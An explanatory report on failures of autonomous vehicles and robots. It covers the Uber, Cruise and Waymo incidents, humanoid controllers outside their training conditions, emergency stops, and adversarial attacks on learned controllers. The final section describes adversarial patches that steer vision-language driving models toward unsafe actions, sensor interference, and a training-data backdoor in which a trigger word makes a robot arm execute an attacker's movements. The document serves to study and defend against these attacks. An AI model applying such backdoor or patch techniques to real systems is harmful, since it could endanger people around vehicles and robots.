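On the evening of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo approached at about 45 mph under the control of Uber's software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed from the car's logs. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor failures. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

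| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
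| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Whenever the object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path from a single position. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths crossed the car's path.

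The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while their label stayed the same.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation, stopping from 44 mph within those limits takes about 41 metres, so the car would have had to start braking a little more than two seconds before impact to stop in time. At that moment, the software was predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

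The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered a rule called action suppression. The rule withheld braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator received no alert during that second. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, which is also the concern with phantom braking.

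After that one second, another rule allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before the crash, would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. If the brakes could have reached their permitted maximum instantly, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph. Slowing the car would also have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

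The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. Volvo simulated its braking system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, avoiding the collision in 17 variations and reducing the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. Still, Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency, which suggests that Uber's braking rules mattered as well as its late recognition.

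The unstable labels probably came from a learned component, because object classifiers of this kind are normally trained networks. But the system's designers chose to have it discard the tracking history, assume that unknown objects stand still, delay braking and not brake just to soften an impact. A tracker that had kept Herzberg's earlier positions could have calculated that she was crossing the road, whatever label the classifier gave her.

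Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision is unavoidable. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made this estimate itself, already knowing the crash in detail.

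The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the impact. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. In its findings, the NTSB described the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path as a risk that Uber failed to manage. The logs record the software's labels, predictions and delays, but it is an inference that any single software change would have saved Herzberg.

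### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted version of the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent worked from Cruise's data and found no sensor, hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman (2024) also examined the crash but relied mainly on the same filing, so it doesn't independently confirm the timings.

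The Cruise car had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than 35 seconds. Its software checked whether she or the Nissan would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the Cruise software began to classify and track her only intermittently.

The pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her only if it had sent a braking command by that moment. It sent its first command 0.25 seconds before impact and slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, although earlier braking could have made the impact less severe.

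After the impact, the software used tracking data from just before contact to work out which side of the car had been hit. By then, only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view of the lidar sensors that supplied the data. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, Cruise's rules required the car to move to the outermost lane, which makes sense after a sideswipe because it gets the car out of traffic. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres.

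A camera on the left side continued to show her feet and lower legs until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. About 5.8 seconds after the impact, the accumulated difference in rotation between the left rear wheel and the other wheels put the car into a fault state, which triggered an immediate stop. The car came to rest three seconds later, having responded to an apparent malfunction without establishing that a person was underneath.

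Exponent named the misjudged side of impact as the root cause of the second movement, and the map error and inaccurate tracking as contributing factors. It did not list the intermittent label among them. After a collision, Cruise's rules treated anything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. This protected against the kind of labelling error that mattered in Tempe, but not against an error in position.

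The published analysis omits many details of the software, so the division here between learned and hand-written parts is partly an inference. Exponent says the prediction model uses deep learning, and the detection and tracking errors probably also began in trained networks. The choice between stopping and pulling over looks like a hand-written rule. Another rule that kept the car stationary until someone had located the person it hit would have prevented the dragging, whichever side the software recorded for the impact. Exponent points out that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before moving.

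These findings come from a firm that Cruise paid rather than a public investigator, though they describe several errors that reflect badly on the company. According to Cruise, its internal analysis found the same causes, and it updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the state's motor vehicle department said this was partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

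### Waymo in San Antonio, 2026

On April 20, 2026, floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo had gotten stuck in floodwater in the city earlier that month. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo states that a car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph limit and proceeded at reduced speed. Waymo describes the general defect as software that may slow the car but not stop it when the car detects such water on higher-speed roads. The report's field for the cause is blank.

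That leaves at least two explanations. The perception software may have underestimated the probability that the water was too deep, or the planner may have responded too weakly to a serious warning. The restriction to higher-speed roads may reflect a planning rule that makes the car less likely to stop in fast traffic, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said that cars typically struggle to estimate how deep a puddle is, and that water can scatter the light from their lasers. He was interviewed about a later incident in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), so his comments are an outside expert's explanation, not a finding about the San Antonio car.

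Uncertainty about depth doesn't by itself justify driving on. A car should stop when

chance that the water is too deep × harm of entering it > harm of stopping

If entering deep water is 50 times as harmful as stopping in the lane, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water ahead is deep exceeds 2%. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for a pothole, because the damage depends on speed, but it helps much less in deep water. A two-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres begins to float when the water reaches about 25 centimetres above it, however slowly the car drove in.

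Waymo cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted in July. Waymo attributed this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a perception error and the second is a planning error, so they need different repairs.

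On the day of the incident, Waymo put an interim remedy in place by changing its maps and adding weather-related limits to keep cars away from higher-speed roads that were likely to flood. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing and required an amended filing. As of December 5, 2026, no such filing appears to be public. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026) that it was working on additional software safeguards.

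Weather-based restrictions work only if the operator knows about the weather in time. In May, an empty Waymo stopped in deep water in Atlanta. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. A passenger told WSB-TV that her Waymo drove through one pool of water that day and then hit another without slowing as much as she expected. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

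Several Waymo robotaxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, when they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but it didn't pause service until around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). These reports don't establish whether the cars stopped deliberately at the water or stalled in it. Stopping deliberately would be an improvement on what happened in San Antonio, even though it blocks traffic.

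Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service again, this time before the forecast storms and unusually high tides arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing early keeps the cars away from floodwater, but it is not evidence that the software now responds to floodwater correctly.

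## Walking robots outside the conditions of their training

A walking robot can move dangerously even when its sensors work and there is no hazard to misinterpret. Its controller has learned how the body responds to the motors in simulated situations. If the body responds differently, the controller can still cause violent movement from accurate readings.

### A teacher that receives the true state

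Like the camera-less walker described earlier, the humanoid controller in *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) learned to walk in 4,096 simulated copies at once. The simulator computes the physics 200 times a second, and the controller runs 50 times a second. In domain randomization, developers vary friction, masses and motor strength between copies, and often also the delay between a sensor reading and the resulting movement. A delay of 20 milliseconds lasts one controller cycle, so the controller acts on where the body was one cycle earlier.

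Walking robots have no sensors for some of the conditions that affect their walking, such as the grip of the ground or the force of a push. Teacher-student training addresses this problem. Reinforcement learning first trains a teacher controller that receives the true state of the simulation. A student controller that receives only what the real robot's sensors can supply then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) first showed that this method works for four-legged robots, according to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024).

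Copying an expert with hidden knowledge is less of a problem here than in driving, because much of that knowledge leaves traces in the sensor readings. Slippery ground, for example, shows up in the joint readings as a foot that moves when it should be still, so a student with a memory can often work out what the teacher knew. In the version by Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, the student minimises

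(distance from the teacher's action)² + 0.5 × (error in reconstructing the terrain and hidden forces)²

The student itself controls the simulated robot during this stage, so it also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

Simulators can contain shortcuts too. When the team built simulated stairs from a grid of heights, the faces that should have been vertical were slightly sloped. The controller learned to exploit the slope and did poorly on real stairs, so the team rebuilt the simulated ones from boxes.

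### When the feet hang free

In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. It receives 111 numbers of the same kinds as the camera-less walker's inputs, and none directly measures whether the feet are on the ground. This rarely matters in ordinary training, where the robot is never off the ground for long. In *Embrace Collisions*, Zhuang and Zhao (2025) point out that designers of earlier humanoid controllers also assumed that only the feet touch the ground, and that they ended training runs when the body tilted too far or sank too low.

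Suppose a standing robot tips forward. The controller swings a leg forward, the foot lands and the robot catches itself. If the robot is hanging from a crane, the foot never lands, and the reaction at the hip pitches the torso further forward. The next reading shows a larger tilt, so the controller orders a larger step. In a simple model,

leg swing = 2 × tilt

next tilt = tilt + c × leg swing

If c is −0.4 on the ground, the tilt shrinks to a fifth of its size each cycle. If c is +0.1 in the air, the tilt grows by 20% each cycle, so one degree becomes 6 degrees after ten cycles and 38 after twenty cycles, or 0.4 seconds. These numbers are invented, and on a real robot gravity, the rope and the motors' limits restrain the growth. But the rule that steadies the robot on the ground can still make its movements grow in the air.

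The low-level controller makes the robot's movements more violent. The G1 in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) uses a K_p of 300 for the knee in the torque rule given earlier, so a target half a radian from the measured angle calls for 150 newton-metres. On the ground, much of that torque holds up the robot's weight, but in the air it accelerates an unloaded leg.

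Dong and colleagues provide the best controlled evidence for this mechanism. They hung simulated robots from a rope and measured how abruptly the controllers' actions changed. Their own controller, trained with simulated rope forces, scored 0.38 (lower is smoother). A version trained without those forces scored 4.52, and two more conventional controllers scored 2.49 and 5.66. They also report that, on the real robot, a conventional controller reacted to the rope's normal swing as though the robot were losing its balance, and oscillated violently, but they give no measurements for that comparison. Their own controller has no rope or contact sensor, so the existing sensor readings must contain enough information for a controller trained on both hanging and falling to tell them apart.

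Hanging a robot from a frame is a routine safety measure. According to Dong and colleagues, operators usually put the robot's feet on the ground, adjust its posture, start the controller and only then release the rope.

### Two videos from 2025

On July 19, 2025, Cix Liv of REK, a company that stages robot fights, posted a video of a humanoid robot hanging from a crane and flailing its arms and legs until the crane fell over. Futurism reported that Liv blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". His explanation fits both the rope experiments and the usual starting order.

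The evidence is still limited. Liv was in a good position to know which software was running, but REK has published no logs of what the controller received or commanded. The model of robot is also uncertain. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) calls it a Unitree H1, while Futurism says it appears to be a G1. Fox News calls it an H1 in the article and a G1 in a caption, and places the scene in a Chinese factory. *Giant fighting robots step into the ring at new San Francisco storefront* (Stone, 2026) reports that REK said its earlier robots were four and a half feet tall, which fits the G1 much better than the 5.9-foot H1. Ngo adds that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some people suspected a publicity stunt. Liv had asked viewers to make the clip go viral to pay for the repairs.

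A separate video, which spread in May 2025, shows what is believed to be an H1 thrashing near two workers in China while tethered to a stand. Outsiders inferred possible causes from the footage. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that the tether at the robot's head may have made it react as if it were falling, but Unitree had not confirmed this. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, a coding error is more likely.

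The reports also differ on how the episode ended. According to heise online, an engineer switched the robot off. Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025) reports that the robot stopped once the crane had lifted it into the air, which would be evidence against loss of ground contact as the cause. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) nevertheless presents a rebalancing fault as established, without adding any evidence for the original guess.

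### Learning when to distrust the terrain map

Miki and colleagues addressed another unfamiliar condition, in which the robot's map of the ground is wrong. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, builds a map of ground heights from lidar or depth cameras, and its controller receives 208 heights from around the feet. The team's earlier controller, which had no map, began to fail at 20-centimetre steps. The new one reliably climbed 30.5-centimetre steps and walked at 1.2 metres per second on flat ground, twice as fast as the earlier one.

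A walking robot's terrain map is often wrong outdoors. A reflective metal floor appeared in the map as a trench. In snow, the map was empty when the stereo cameras found no texture to match. At other times, it placed the ground at the top of the snow, although the robot's feet sank below that level. The map also showed tall grass as solid and overhanging branches as tall obstacles.

The team therefore corrupted the map while training the student. In 60% of the training runs the map had ordinary noise. In 30% it had large offsets, as happens when the robot misjudges its own position or the ground gives way. In the remaining 10% the noise was so large that the map contained no useful information. The student combines its inputs in a belief encoder:

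b′ = RNN(body readings, map features, memory)

α = σ(g_a(b′))

b = g_b(b′) + α ⊙ map features

RNN is a network with a memory, and g_a and g_b are smaller networks. The function σ turns each entry of α into a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the corresponding map feature enters the belief b directly. If the map shows solid ground and the foot sinks, α can fall. The belief then depends mostly on the body readings and the memory, though some map information still gets through in b′. The network learns when to lower α through training that aims to bring the student closer to the teacher, whose map was always right.

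To see how the belief b changed, Miki and colleagues trained a decoder to turn it back into terrain heights. When the robot stepped on a foam block that looked solid, the estimated height dropped soon after contact and stayed corrected after the foot lifted. When a step was transparent, the robot walked as if on flat ground until it hit the step, then raised its estimate. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed. On the way down, its front feet landed hard, but it kept its balance.

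In the field, the robot completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike with 120 metres of ascent in 78 minutes, two minutes more than a hiking planner suggests for people. It did not fall, though people had to reattach one of its shoes and change the batteries. In the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, four of the robots covered more than 1,700 metres underground, through dust, fog and smoke, without a fall.

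This controller learned to rely less on a faulty map, but not on faulty joint sensors. The student's training added map errors only to the terrain heights, and the controller uses its body readings to detect a bad map. The method also works because the robot can check the ground by touching it, with little risk. A car in fog can't check for hidden obstacles this way because it would crash into them.

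Foot contact also comes too late to help a walking robot at the edge of a drop. The edge hides the ground below, which leaves a gap in the map, and the controller fills the gap with a continuous surface. The team warns that the robot might step off and fall. They suggest making the controller's uncertainty explicit, so that the robot could test doubtful ground with a foot first.

### More contacts, faster movement and falls

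Four-legged robots have since become much faster. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a single controller that lets a robot cross stairs, hurdles, gaps and stepping stones using only onboard sensors. The robot reaches 6 metres per second when it drops from a height. At that speed and 50 cycles a second, it travels 12 centimetres per cycle, so it has less time to recover if the map turns out to be wrong when a foot lands.

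Recent work has trained humanoids in a wider range of situations. *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026) notes that controllers trained to imitate human movements generally assume flat ground, so a robot that dances well may be unable to adapt to a step. *Locomotion Beyond Feet* (2026) combines vision with support from the hands, knees and elbows, for example to crawl under a chair. Zhuang and Zhao trained a G1 to roll on the floor and get up. They had to change the rule for ending a training run, because the old rule counted lying down as a failure. The new rule ends a run when the robot is too far from its target posture at the time it should have reached that posture.

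Lei, Cao and colleagues (*KungfuAthleteBot*, 2026) start some training runs from random fallen positions so that one controller learns both martial arts movements and how to get up. Their real robot recovers from a fall in about 0.7 seconds. Disney Research has instead trained a robot to fall in ways that reduce damage, according to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025).

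Fast recovery from a fall can endanger people nearby. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes a G1 that lost its balance at a show in China in early 2026. A man, apparently its operator, tried to catch it, and the robot thrashed on the ground and hit him in the face. Eren Chen, who says he works for the robot maker Booster Robotics, blamed a controller trained to stand up no matter what. Chen is an outsider, and apparently works for a competitor, but his concern is reasonable. A controller with only body readings and commands as inputs can't detect that a face is within reach of the robot's foot, and a reward for getting up quickly doesn't encourage it to move gently.

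### Stopping a machine that has to balance

The usual emergency stop for a factory robot cuts the power. An arm bolted to the floor can then lock its brakes and stay in place, but a standing humanoid falls over. The H1 weighs 47 kilograms and is 1.8 metres tall. If it tipped over like a rigid pole, its head would hit the ground at about 7 metres per second. A limp robot would fold up and land closer to its feet, but could still injure someone next to it.

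Damping is a gentler option. Setting K_p to zero reduces the torque rule to −K_d × joint speed, which resists movement but can't hold a posture. According to MyBotShop's *Unitree H1*, a distributor's guide, the H1's emergency stop puts the robot into damping and it sinks to the ground, so people have to keep the area clear. Damping or cutting the power is a good response for a robot thrashing on a crane, because the rope carries its weight instead of its feet.

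Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, propose a stop that keeps the motors on. A separate fallback controller brings the robot to a stable standing posture. This doesn't work from every state, for example if the robot is already falling, so the team defines

V(x) = probability that the fallback, started in state x, reaches the standing posture in time without a fall or forbidden collision on the way

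A state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is above a chosen threshold. To estimate V, the researchers started the fallback from thousands of simulated states and trained a network to predict the outcome. In their task, a G1 picked up an object from a conveyor cart and carried it away. When a stop failed, it was typically because the arms hit something on the way to the final posture while the legs stood still. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so the stopping movement could itself cause a collision.

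On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so it raised many false alarms. In simulation, a stricter threshold caught 99.4% of unsafe states but accepted only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that exceeding 99% meets an industrial reliability level called SIL 2, but a simulated prediction rate for one task is weak evidence for that.

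The predictions also depend on floor friction. When the researchers raised the simulated friction above the normal range, recognition of unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. They attribute the drop to the robot no longer sliding a little to absorb the movement, so the abrupt stop tipped it over the edges of its feet. The researchers have not yet connected the network to the switch that would trigger a stop, and they leave that to future work.

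## Inputs altered on purpose

Developers often prepare walking robots for faulty sensors by adding random errors during training. An attacker can instead choose the error that does the most harm. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a controller that normally won the video game Pong by 21 points. When they changed each pixel by at most one brightness level, the controller lost by 21 points.

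### Why a chosen change does more than noise

Suppose a controller computes its steering angle as a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels. Raising any pixel's brightness by one level turns the wheel by 0.001 degrees, left for some pixels and right for others. If an attacker shifts every pixel by two levels in whichever direction steers left, the wheel turns by 20 degrees. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically turn it by 0.2 degrees. With n equally important inputs, the ratio between the two effects is √n, so an attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the size of the image.

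For very small input changes, a neural network often behaves much like a weighted sum. Zhang and colleagues compared random errors with deliberate attacks on simulated walking robots, with the same limit on how far each sensor reading could move. Random errors reduced the average reward of the one-legged Hopper by 8%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 77%. For a simulated humanoid, random errors did not reduce the reward, but the strongest attack reduced it by 83%. Tests with only random errors would have made both controllers look robust.

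Errors chosen by an attacker also add up over a run. If a car at 20 metres per second follows a path whose curvature is wrong by 0.001 per metre, it is 0.2 metres off course after one second and 1.8 metres off after three. Random errors change direction from frame to frame and largely cancel, but an attacker can push the car in the same direction in every frame. As the car drifts, distribution shift can cause further mistakes.

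### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues describe this situation mathematically. For each true state s, a set B(s) contains the observations that an attacker could substitute for the correct one. The attacker's strategy, ν, picks one of them:

ν(s) ∈ B(s)

a ~ π(a | ν(s))

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

The controller chooses its action a from the false observation ν(s), but the next state s′ follows from the true state s. For example, a car with a false GPS position may plan a route that would be safe from that position but leads into a wall from its true one. In the experiments, B(s) contains every observation whose readings are all within a limit ε of their true values. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward against the worst ν.

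Partial observability, by contrast, assumes that sensor errors follow fixed probabilities. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) also distinguishes the state-adversarial process from problems in which the world itself behaves differently. The state-adversarial process covers a false joint reading but not a slippery floor.

Acting at random can be better than following the normally best policy under a worst-case attack. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the normally best policy earns no reward once the attacker misreports the states, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some. They also prove that, under such attacks, some problems have no policy that is best in every state.

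Another of their theorems limits the damage:

largest loss of value ≤ α × D

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest reward

Here D is the largest shift the attacker can cause in the probabilities of the controller's actions, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With a typical γ of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but the value cannot fall by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit on the loss only when D is below about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to training, because it shows that a controller whose actions barely change within B(s) is safe from large losses.

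### Digital images, objects and sensor signals

An attacker needs access to the machine's software to alter an image after the camera has captured it. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, assumed an attacker had such access to two small research cars that drove at 1 to 2 metres per second. Altered images changed the physical cars' steering, but so did overwriting the steering command, which took almost no computation. An attacker with this access may therefore have little reason to alter the images.

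Placing an object in the scene requires no such access. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues put altered advertisements on a simulated bus shelter and billboard. Three driving models then recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in about 75% of frames, up from about 5%. The team describes the experiments as closed-loop, but these figures count recommendations rather than collisions. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches in open loop on recorded drives, and the share of one planner's paths with an unsafe time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

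An attacker can also disturb the sensor itself. Sound can disrupt a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference can add coloured strips. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated both effects in closed loop. When they blurred every frame, the driving score of a model called Transfuser fell from 100 to 0.13. Blurring about two frames a second still reduced it to 36. The car's other sensors worked normally throughout but did not prevent these drops.

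The test used only one route, and the results were erratic. Interfuser, the other model tested, scored 74 without an attack and 100 under one of the severe electromagnetic attacks. The collapse under constant blur is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences are weak evidence of an effect.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-loop tests of robot arms in simulation and on a real arm. With one kind of patch in view, OpenVLA failed all its simulated tasks, SpatialVLA failed 55% and π0-fast, a variant of π0, failed 25%. On the real arm, π0-fast failed 42.5% of the time, and in one trial the arm crashed into a rubbish bin.

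These figures count every failed task as a success for the attack. Versions of π0-fast that the team had retrained for another experiment failed 22% to 25% of simulated tasks and 40% of real ones without an attack, so the patch may have had little effect on π0-fast. The OpenVLA result is much clearer, because its retrained versions failed only 8% to 12% of tasks without an attack.

In the other experiment, the team altered 4% of the training recordings to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen signal. When a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained the word "magic", the real arm carried out the attacker's sequence of movements in 50% of trials. This is better evidence that an attacker can control the arm, since an ordinary failure would rarely produce that exact sequence.

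An attacker may not need to know which model a robot uses. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) made patches that substantially raised failure rates in simulation without knowing the model's architecture (*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*). *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes objects that make a robot's grasp fail when they are placed in the scene.

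### When a fooled detector does not fool the car

A car approaching a stop sign has many chances to detect it, so an attack that works in most camera frames can still fail. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed altered stop signs outdoors and measured how often detection software missed them at each distance. They then made a simulated car miss signs at the same rates. The most effective pattern had a reported success rate of 71%, but the car never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds.

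That 71% is also misleading because it averages over distances up to 45 metres, and this detector couldn't detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same calculation, it missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time. But when the team designed attacks around the car's braking distance and the rest of its software, the share of runs with a violation rose by around 70 percentage points. The failure of the earlier attacks therefore doesn't show that such cars are safe from better-designed ones.

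*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported in 2019 that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader physical test on four recent car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three attempts, both against the same car's stop-sign display. The test measured whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it braked.

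Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. Suppose an attack fools the detector half the time and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign. Hiding a real sign requires the attack to work all ten times, which happens in 1 of 1,024 approaches, while making the car remember a fake sign requires it to work only once, which happens in 1,023 of 1,024.

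The team suggests this memory may be a major reason so many attacks failed. Their results offer only limited support for that, because the one car they fooled had such a memory and the one without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' detectors probably mattered too.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training alters the training inputs to cause the largest possible error and then adjusts the network to reduce that error. In the notation used earlier for behaviour cloning, it minimises

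(1/n) Σ max L(a_i, π_θ(o_i + δ_i))

where the maximum is over all changes δ_i within the limit ε. Zhang and colleagues compared a reinforcement-learning version of this with a penalty on changes in action:

penalty = Σ max ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖²

The maximum is over every observation ŝ in B(s), and the sum is over the states visited in training. This simplified form directly penalises dependence on the observation.

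| Training | Hopper's reward, no attack | Hopper's reward, strongest attack | Humanoid's reward, no attack | Humanoid's reward, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,168 | 734 | 5,271 | 884 |
| Under attack for half the steps | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| Penalty on changes in action | 3,523 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Adversarial training left both robots barely able to perform the task, whereas the penalty improved their results with and without an attack. But the penalty can also suppress a necessary reaction. If B(s) is large enough to include observations of both a clear path and an obstacle, the penalty discourages the controller from responding to them differently.

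Lechner and colleagues found in 2021 that adversarial training changed both the number and the kinds of errors their person-following robot made. They distinguish transient errors, which affect isolated inputs, from conditional errors, which affect one region of inputs, and systematic errors, which affect all inputs. After standard training, the network that read the operator's gestures switched the robot on or off by mistake twice in seven scenarios. After adversarial training against changes of two brightness levels, it did so 18 times. These errors were spread across all the scenarios, which fits the transient type.

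The team trained three versions of the lidar network with increasingly strict guarantees against driving forward when an obstacle was within 20 centimetres. From least to most strict, these versions completed five, four and none of the seven scenarios, while the standard network completed all seven. The two milder versions failed only while driving forward, near the edge of the situations that the guarantee covered, so these were conditional errors. However, these scores measure only task success, and an attack could still make the standard network drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away.

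A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models with larger networks and newer training methods. In closed-loop driving simulation, most models with standard training completed all 200 runs without leaving the road in the seasons they were trained on. No model with strong adversarial training could drive safely, and such training also made driving worse in autumn scenes, which none of the models had been trained on.

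The gesture results were more encouraging. With newer adversarial training, the largest network correctly classified 88.9% of new images and 89.7% of attacked ones, compared with 85.9% and 20.8% under standard training. The best network with standard training correctly classified 94.1% of new images but had almost no protection against attacks. The team concluded that, overall, the loss of accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness. For gestures, however, losing about five percentage points of accuracy could be worthwhile if attacks are a serious concern.

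### Guarantees and cross-checks

A certified bound is a proven limit on how far any permitted change to the input, meaning any change within B(s), can move the controller's output. For example, it might guarantee that the steering angle stays between 1.8 and 2.3 degrees. Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions in a run that they can prove no permitted change would alter. One of their Pong controllers won every point under attack even though this share was zero, so a missing guarantee doesn't mean that a successful attack exists.

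A guarantee that the action won't change doesn't mean the action is right, and it applies only to the changes in B(s). If B(s) lets each pixel change by only one or two brightness levels, the guarantee doesn't cover a patch, which can change part of the image completely.

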